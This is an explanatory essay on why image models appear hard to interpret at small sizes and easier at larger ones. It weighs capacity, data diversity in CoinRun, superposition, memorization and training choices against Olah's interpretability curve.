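The ordering came up in a discussion of a graph Olah had drawn, which plots models' readability against their strength. Hubinger described the graph in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Readability starts high, because simple models such as linear regression have coefficients that are easy to understand. It then drops into the "valley of confused abstractions", rises to a peak of clear concepts at about human-level performance, and falls again as the concepts become alien. In the comments, Olah said he expected alien concepts to be very useful to anyone who could absorb them, but to take more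 and more effort to understand.

At the time, Olah called Hubinger's post a pretty accurate description of his own views. In a later comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he wrote more cautiously that people should not take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition.

The vertical axis is also ambiguous. One commenter suggested that it might show the total amount of a model's ability that people can understand, rather than the share. These two measures can rank models differently. A person can account for all 7,850 numbers in a softmax regression on MNIST. The largest piece of a network that Olah's team had carefully understood by 2021 had about 50,000 parameters, over six times as many. That would be less than 1% of a network the size of InceptionV1.

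Olah offered several explanations for why image models seem to become harder to understand and then easier: limited capacity, overfitting, superposition, interactions between these, and peculiarities of vision models. He suspected the cause was a mixture of these.

### Limited capacity

Olah's original idea behind the curve was that a weak model cannot express the right concept, so it combines several bad rules of thumb that are more complicated than the concept itself. The linear CIFAR-10 classifier's horse template has two heads, which shows how limited capacity can distort a template. If the pruned MNIST network really distinguishes 7s from 1s by how far the ink extends from the centre of mass, it may be using a rule of thumb of the kind Olah meant.

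Capacity alone doesn't explain readability, because networks of the same size and about the same accuracy can differ in how readable they are. Baek and colleagues' harmonic loss gave cleaner templates with almost no drop in performance, as did moderate input noise in Pearce and colleagues' bilinear networks and dropout in Srivastava and colleagues' autoencoders. In each comparison, both networks had the capacity for the readable solution, but only one kind of training produced it.

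These pairs differ mainly in how the weights look, so capacity could still affect whether units can be named. Tripling the width of AlexNet's fifth layer produced many more unique detectors. Pearce and colleagues also found that the top eigenvectors of larger bilinear networks were more similar across training runs, as one might expect if the rules a small network learns depend more on chance. But among the ImageNet networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, the larger ones were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

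The curve is hard to test because it falls, rises and falls again, so it can fit almost any pair of networks unless someone specifies in advance where each one lies on it. A more direct test would be to train MNIST networks of many widths on the same images and have people score the hidden units without knowing each network's width.

### Training on more levels of a game

Perhaps the data matter more than the network. A network that trains on few or very similar examples can succeed by using details that happen to work for those examples but may not correspond to anything a person would name. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to avoid enemies and buzzsaws and reach a coin at the end of each level. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how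 many different ones the network trained on.

The network receives a 64 × 64 pixel picture, chooses an action, and estimates its chance of reaching the coin. For each trained network, the researchers calculated how much the channels of the third convolutional layer contributed to this estimate, and combined the channels into eight features. Two researchers then scored each feature on whether it consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. For example, a feature that responded to background scenery should have no effect.

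The table averages the results for two networks per row. The last two columns summarize four scores, one from each researcher for each network.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
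| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks had the same architecture and completed more than 99% of their training levels, so limited capacity cannot explain the difference. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how much time was left in each one, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

Readability and performance on new levels did not always rise together. As the number of training levels grew from 100 to 1,000, the share of new levels the networks completed rose by 11 percentage points, but the networks did not become more readable. From 10,000 to 30,000 training levels, readability rose by about 17 points and performance by little more than one.

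Hilton and colleagues propose that readable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. They call this the diversity hypothesis and consider it "highly unproven". The scores were subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 53% and the other 9%. The researchers did not see the number of levels but could partly guess it from how smoothly the network's estimates changed, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Olah also guided the project, so its results are not independent support for his explanation.

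Varying the training data in one respect did not make the whole network readable. The game CoinRun randomizes the layout of its levels but has only a handful of visual patterns, and the researchers found readable features mainly in the layer that locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorized combinations of colours, and later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. Feature visualization produced only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Randomizing the game's graphics did not help, perhaps because the network could still win by recognizing small arrangements of pixels.

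### Narrow data in image classifiers

Olah suggested that ImageNet models may be more readable because their data set is harder and they overfit less. But small MNIST networks hardly overfit in the usual sense. If a network classifies 98% of new digits correctly, its accuracy on the training digits can be at most two percentage points higher. The problem is more likely that the test digits vary as little as the training digits. Both sets are centred and nearly black and white, so a rule that depends on the centring works on both.

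Hilton and colleagues mention the same difficulty with CoinRun. To measure what a network loses from the game's lack of visual variety, they would have to test it on levels from a wider class of games. For MNIST, the equivalent test would use digits that are off-centre, on textured backgrounds or in different colours.

Even with 12 million training images, Bachmann and colleagues' fully connected networks developed structured templates only when the images were randomly shifted and cropped, which made them more varied. This result fits the diversity hypothesis better than the idea that only the number of images matters.

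*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measures how widely other vision models share the features of four versions of AlexNet, trained on faces, scenes, ImageNet or another collection of object photographs. The ranking fits the idea that broader data lead to more widely shared features, but the differences were small and, according to the paper, the comparison cannot establish a causal effect. People also may not be able to name a feature that many networks learn.

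### Three features in two units

Neurons can also be hard to read because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Even if every feature is understandable, the network cannot give each one its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies this in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer units and are trained to reconstruct the list.

Suppose that a network has to record whether an image contains a loop, a hook or a bar, using only units A and B. It can represent each feature as a direction, with the three directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

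loop = (1, 0), hook = (−½, 0.87), bar = (−½, −0.87).

If several features are present, the network adds their directions. To recover a feature, it multiplies the activations of A and B by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

| Features present | Unit A | Unit B | Scores for loop, hook, bar | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 | 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Hook | −½ | 0.87 | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
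| Bar | −½ | −0.87 | −½, −½, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Loop and hook | ½ | 0.87 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network perfectly recovers a feature that occurs alone because the ReLU removes the negative scores. It makes mistakes only when features occur together, so the triangle works best when they are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each feature is present in 5% of images, independently of the others, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004. Giving the loop and the hook a unit each and always guessing the average for the bar would raise the error to about 0.048. But if each feature is present in half of the images, the triangle's error is about 0.56, compared with 0.25 for leaving out the bar.

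Without a ReLU, the negative scores would remain, and storing extra features this way would never be worthwhile. Softmax regression has no ReLU, so this kind of superposition cannot make it hard to read.

Someone who named each unit after the feature that activates it most would call A a loop detector and B a hook detector, and would find no unit for the bar. Turning all three directions by 60 degrees would leave the network's output unchanged, but A would then be ½ for both loops and bars, so it would be polysemantic even though all three features have simple names.

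The network can rotate its feature directions freely because its hidden units have no ReLU. *Toy Models of Superposition* explains that an activation function on each unit prevents this and may encourage features to line up with units. That could be why Bau and colleagues found AlexNet's units easier to name than random directions.

### Whether superposition explains the ordering

Some evidence suggests that a vision network is more readable than its individual units are. In a small pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares 100 random units with 100 random directions from a sparse autoencoder. In an automated evaluation of images generated for each, 28% of the units and 74% of the directions met the criterion for success. The paper describes this result as consistent with superposition.

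However, a higher score for directions does not prove that there are more features than units. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that units can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, a network might store two features in two units, but along directions at 45 degrees to them. Both units would then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own unit.

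To measure superposition itself, Bereska and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i),

and dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition. Four equally active features have F = 4, so in a layer with two units the result is 2. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, F is only about 1.2. In toy networks, where the right answer is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

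They applied it to networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, among others. Dropout reduced superposition, which might help explain the cleaner templates in Srivastava and colleagues' autoencoder. Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features when the task was hard or the network small, but could increase it when the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare. The clearer gradients of adversarially trained networks therefore do not necessarily mean less superposition.

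Superposition could explain Olah's ordering only if InceptionV1 had less of it than a small MNIST network. Olah notes that larger models may sometimes store fewer features in superposition, but he gives no measurements for the networks he ranked. Sparsity alone suggests that InceptionV1 should have more superposition, because a dog's ear is probably much rarer in ImageNet than a vertical stroke is in MNIST, and rarer features give a network more reason to use it. InceptionV1 has more units than a small MNIST network, but also many more features to store in them.

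### Memorized examples as features

Overfitting could cause a lot of superposition even with a simple data set. A feature that detects one particular training image is as sparse as a feature can be, and no two of these features are ever active together on the training data. In the example with the loop, hook and bar, the network failed only when features occurred together. If the three features each detected a different training image, the network would never fail this way on the training data.

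Two units can hold many more than three memorized images. With ten, the directions can point to the corners of a regular decagon. On each image, the correct score is 1 and the next highest is cos 36°, or about 0.81. A bias of −0.81 followed by a ReLU leaves 0.19 for the correct image and zero for the other nine, and larger weights can raise the 0.19 to 1.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found such polygons in trained networks. Their artificial data had 10,000 features, each present in one example in 1,000, and most of their networks had only two hidden units. With few training examples, the feature directions formed a messy scatter, while the activations for the training examples formed a neat polygon. With many, the network represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. In between, both the feature directions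 and the activations were messy, and the error on new data rose and then fell as the number of training examples increased.

These networks suggest that a network can look confused only because the reader is looking for the wrong kind of feature. However, this result depends partly on the artificial data. Henighan and colleagues made memorization easier by giving all the examples the same length and making features so rare that two examples seldom had any in common, whereas two MNIST images of a 1 share most of their ink.

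One commenter on the LessWrong post *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* questioned whether the polygons count as memorization. The commenter argued that with fewer examples than features, treating each example as a feature is a simpler explanation of the data, and nothing in the training data shows that it is wrong. Olah agreed that this solution could be reasonable, but replied that only the networks that represented the real features did better than chance on new data.

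Whether a network learns the real features may depend on how often each one occurs in the training set. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, found that networks began to learn them once each appeared about ten times, although the pattern was less clear with more hidden units. If something similar is true of photographs, a larger data set would help mainly by including more examples of rare features.

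### Memorized digits in an MNIST network

Olah looked for memorized examples in an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 units, and described the result in a comment published with Henighan and colleagues' paper. If h_i is the list of hidden activations for training image i, he calculated

D_i = max_v (v·h_i)² / Σ_j (v·h_j)²,

where the sum includes all the training images. This finds the direction v in which image i accounts for the largest possible share of the total squared response. A value of 1 means that there is a direction to which only that image contributes.

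Most images had similar values, but a few, which tended to be strange-looking digits, had values almost 100 times higher. The average over the whole training set can be at most 512/60,000, or about 0.009. If a typical image is near that limit, the most extreme images each have a direction almost to themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the two researchers who solved Casper's MNIST challenge, repeated the measurement and got nearly the same result.

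Olah called the evidence "far from conclusive". An oddly shaped digit could have unusual activations even if the network had never trained on it, so a commenter on LessWrong asked for the same measurement on test digits. Another commenter described counterfactual memorization, which compares networks trained with and without a particular example. If networks trained without the strange digits classified them just as well, memorization would be an unlikely explanation for their high values.

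Even if the network memorized these digits, that would not explain why its other units are hard to read, because only a few images had very high values, while irregular templates seem to be common in networks of this kind. Olah's proposed interaction between overfitting and superposition is plausible, but for image classifiers the evidence comes mainly from artificial data and this one preliminary measurement.

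### Small language models and small image models

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the dip in readability occurs in language models. He pointed out that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, while transformers are fairly easy to interpret at one layer and get harder as they grow. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* responds that this could still fit Olah's curve if current language models had not yet reached the other side of the valley. Nanda's observation therefore doesn't refute the curve, but it shows that small networks aren't necessarily confusing.

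A reply to Olah's comment offers an explanation. Words and whole numbers are discrete, which may favour clean logical algorithms, whereas an image model has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. The reply gives the example of a tiny network for modular addition, which was very clean and interpretable. (Modular addition works like a clock, so that with 31 numbers, 20 + 15 gives 4.)

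But discrete inputs do not guarantee a readable network. Baek and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to add numbers modulo 31. One easily understood solution places the numbers around a circle, where adding numbers means adding angles. Networks trained with harmonic loss learned such a circle in almost every run. Those trained with the usual loss often did not, and without weight decay they often failed to generalize at all. Another counterexample is the small transformer in Casper's second challenge, which seemed to interpolate between examples instead of applying a formula.

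Olah thinks superposition is the main obstacle to reading language models, because their features are typically much sparser than those of vision models. Image and text networks could therefore show the same ordering by size for different reasons.

### Choosing between equally accurate weights

Olah's list leaves out the training choices that changed readability most clearly in small networks. Many sets of weights give almost the same predictions on a data set, and ordinary training does little to favor the readable ones. Harmonic loss, input noise and Neyshabur's sparsity penalty all discourage useless weights.

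The less readable network could have represented the cleaner solution, and its weights can do equally well on test images, so the problem is neither limited capacity nor overfitting in the usual sense. If this explanation is right, readability should improve whenever training penalizes weights that contribute nothing, even if accuracy stays the same.

A penalty on useless weights cannot easily explain why so many units in AlexNet respond to things we can name, though. Removing useless weights makes it easier to see which parts of an image a unit uses. But a unit that responds to wheels also has to combine many different patterns in the right way, and the penalty doesn't specify which ones. The task may determine that. For example, AlexNet developed more object detectors when trained to recognize scenes than when trained to recognize ImageNet's classes.

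### Familiar concepts and hidden mechanisms

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that it is hard to reason confidently about a network's concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. He thought this applied even to stronger image classifiers, which he accepted seem to use concepts close to human ones. He added that a wide enough search with feature visualization finds bizarre images that resemble nothing, which suggests that people don't really know what the units represent.

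Filan also made a comparison with the brain. People easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of neurons. Similarly, even if InceptionV1 used only familiar concepts, they might not be easy to find in its weights.

An experiment by Hilton and colleagues shows that researchers can name a feature correctly and still miss part of the mechanism. After identifying a buzzsaw feature in their CoinRun network, they edited the weights to stop later layers from using it. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed, so the network had been using the feature to avoid buzzsaws. But when they instead made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edited network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the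 researchers had not found.

In the same discussion, Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team at OpenAI, suggested testing whether an interpretable version of a network can replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. The interpretable version may round weights or leave out those that have no effect. The bilinear digit classifiers come close to passing, since a few eigenvectors per digit preserve nearly all of their accuracy. A list of named units in AlexNet couldn't pass, because names don't specify how to compute anything.

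The work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 partly answers Filan, because it includes a hand-built version of the circuit. He acknowledged that this line of research reveals something about a network's internals, but did not expect manually inspecting weights and neurons to scale.

### Everything that changes along the ordering

None of these explanations can be confirmed from the ordering alone, because several things change at every step.

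| Step in the ordering | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Softmax regression to one hidden layer | Depth, number of weights, accuracy |
| One hidden layer to large convolutional networks | Depth, size, locality, weight sharing, sometimes the data set |
| Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to AlexNet | Data set, image size, number of classes, filter size |
| AlexNet to InceptionV1 | Depth, connections, far fewer parameters, researchers' effort |

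AlexNet and InceptionV1 were trained on the same data set, so the diversity of the images cannot explain why InceptionV1 would be more readable. Its greater depth could explain it. So could the attention researchers have given it, since a unit that seems to match no nameable feature after a few minutes of study may turn out to match one after a few weeks.

Image size matters too, because a CIFAR-10 network can seem less readable than AlexNet just because its images are so small.

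Hilton and colleagues' design would separate some of these factors for classifiers. Researchers could train one architecture on ImageNet subsets with different numbers of classes but the same number of images, then have people score each network's units without knowing which subset it was trained on. They should include many units, because small samples give less reliable averages. In a pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people judged 80 units of DINOv2, a large vision model, and the average score was 0.556. Averages from random samples of ten units typically varied by 0.029, compared with 0.006 for samples of 60. For a fixed number of judgments, covering more units got closer to the full result than collecting more judgments per unit.
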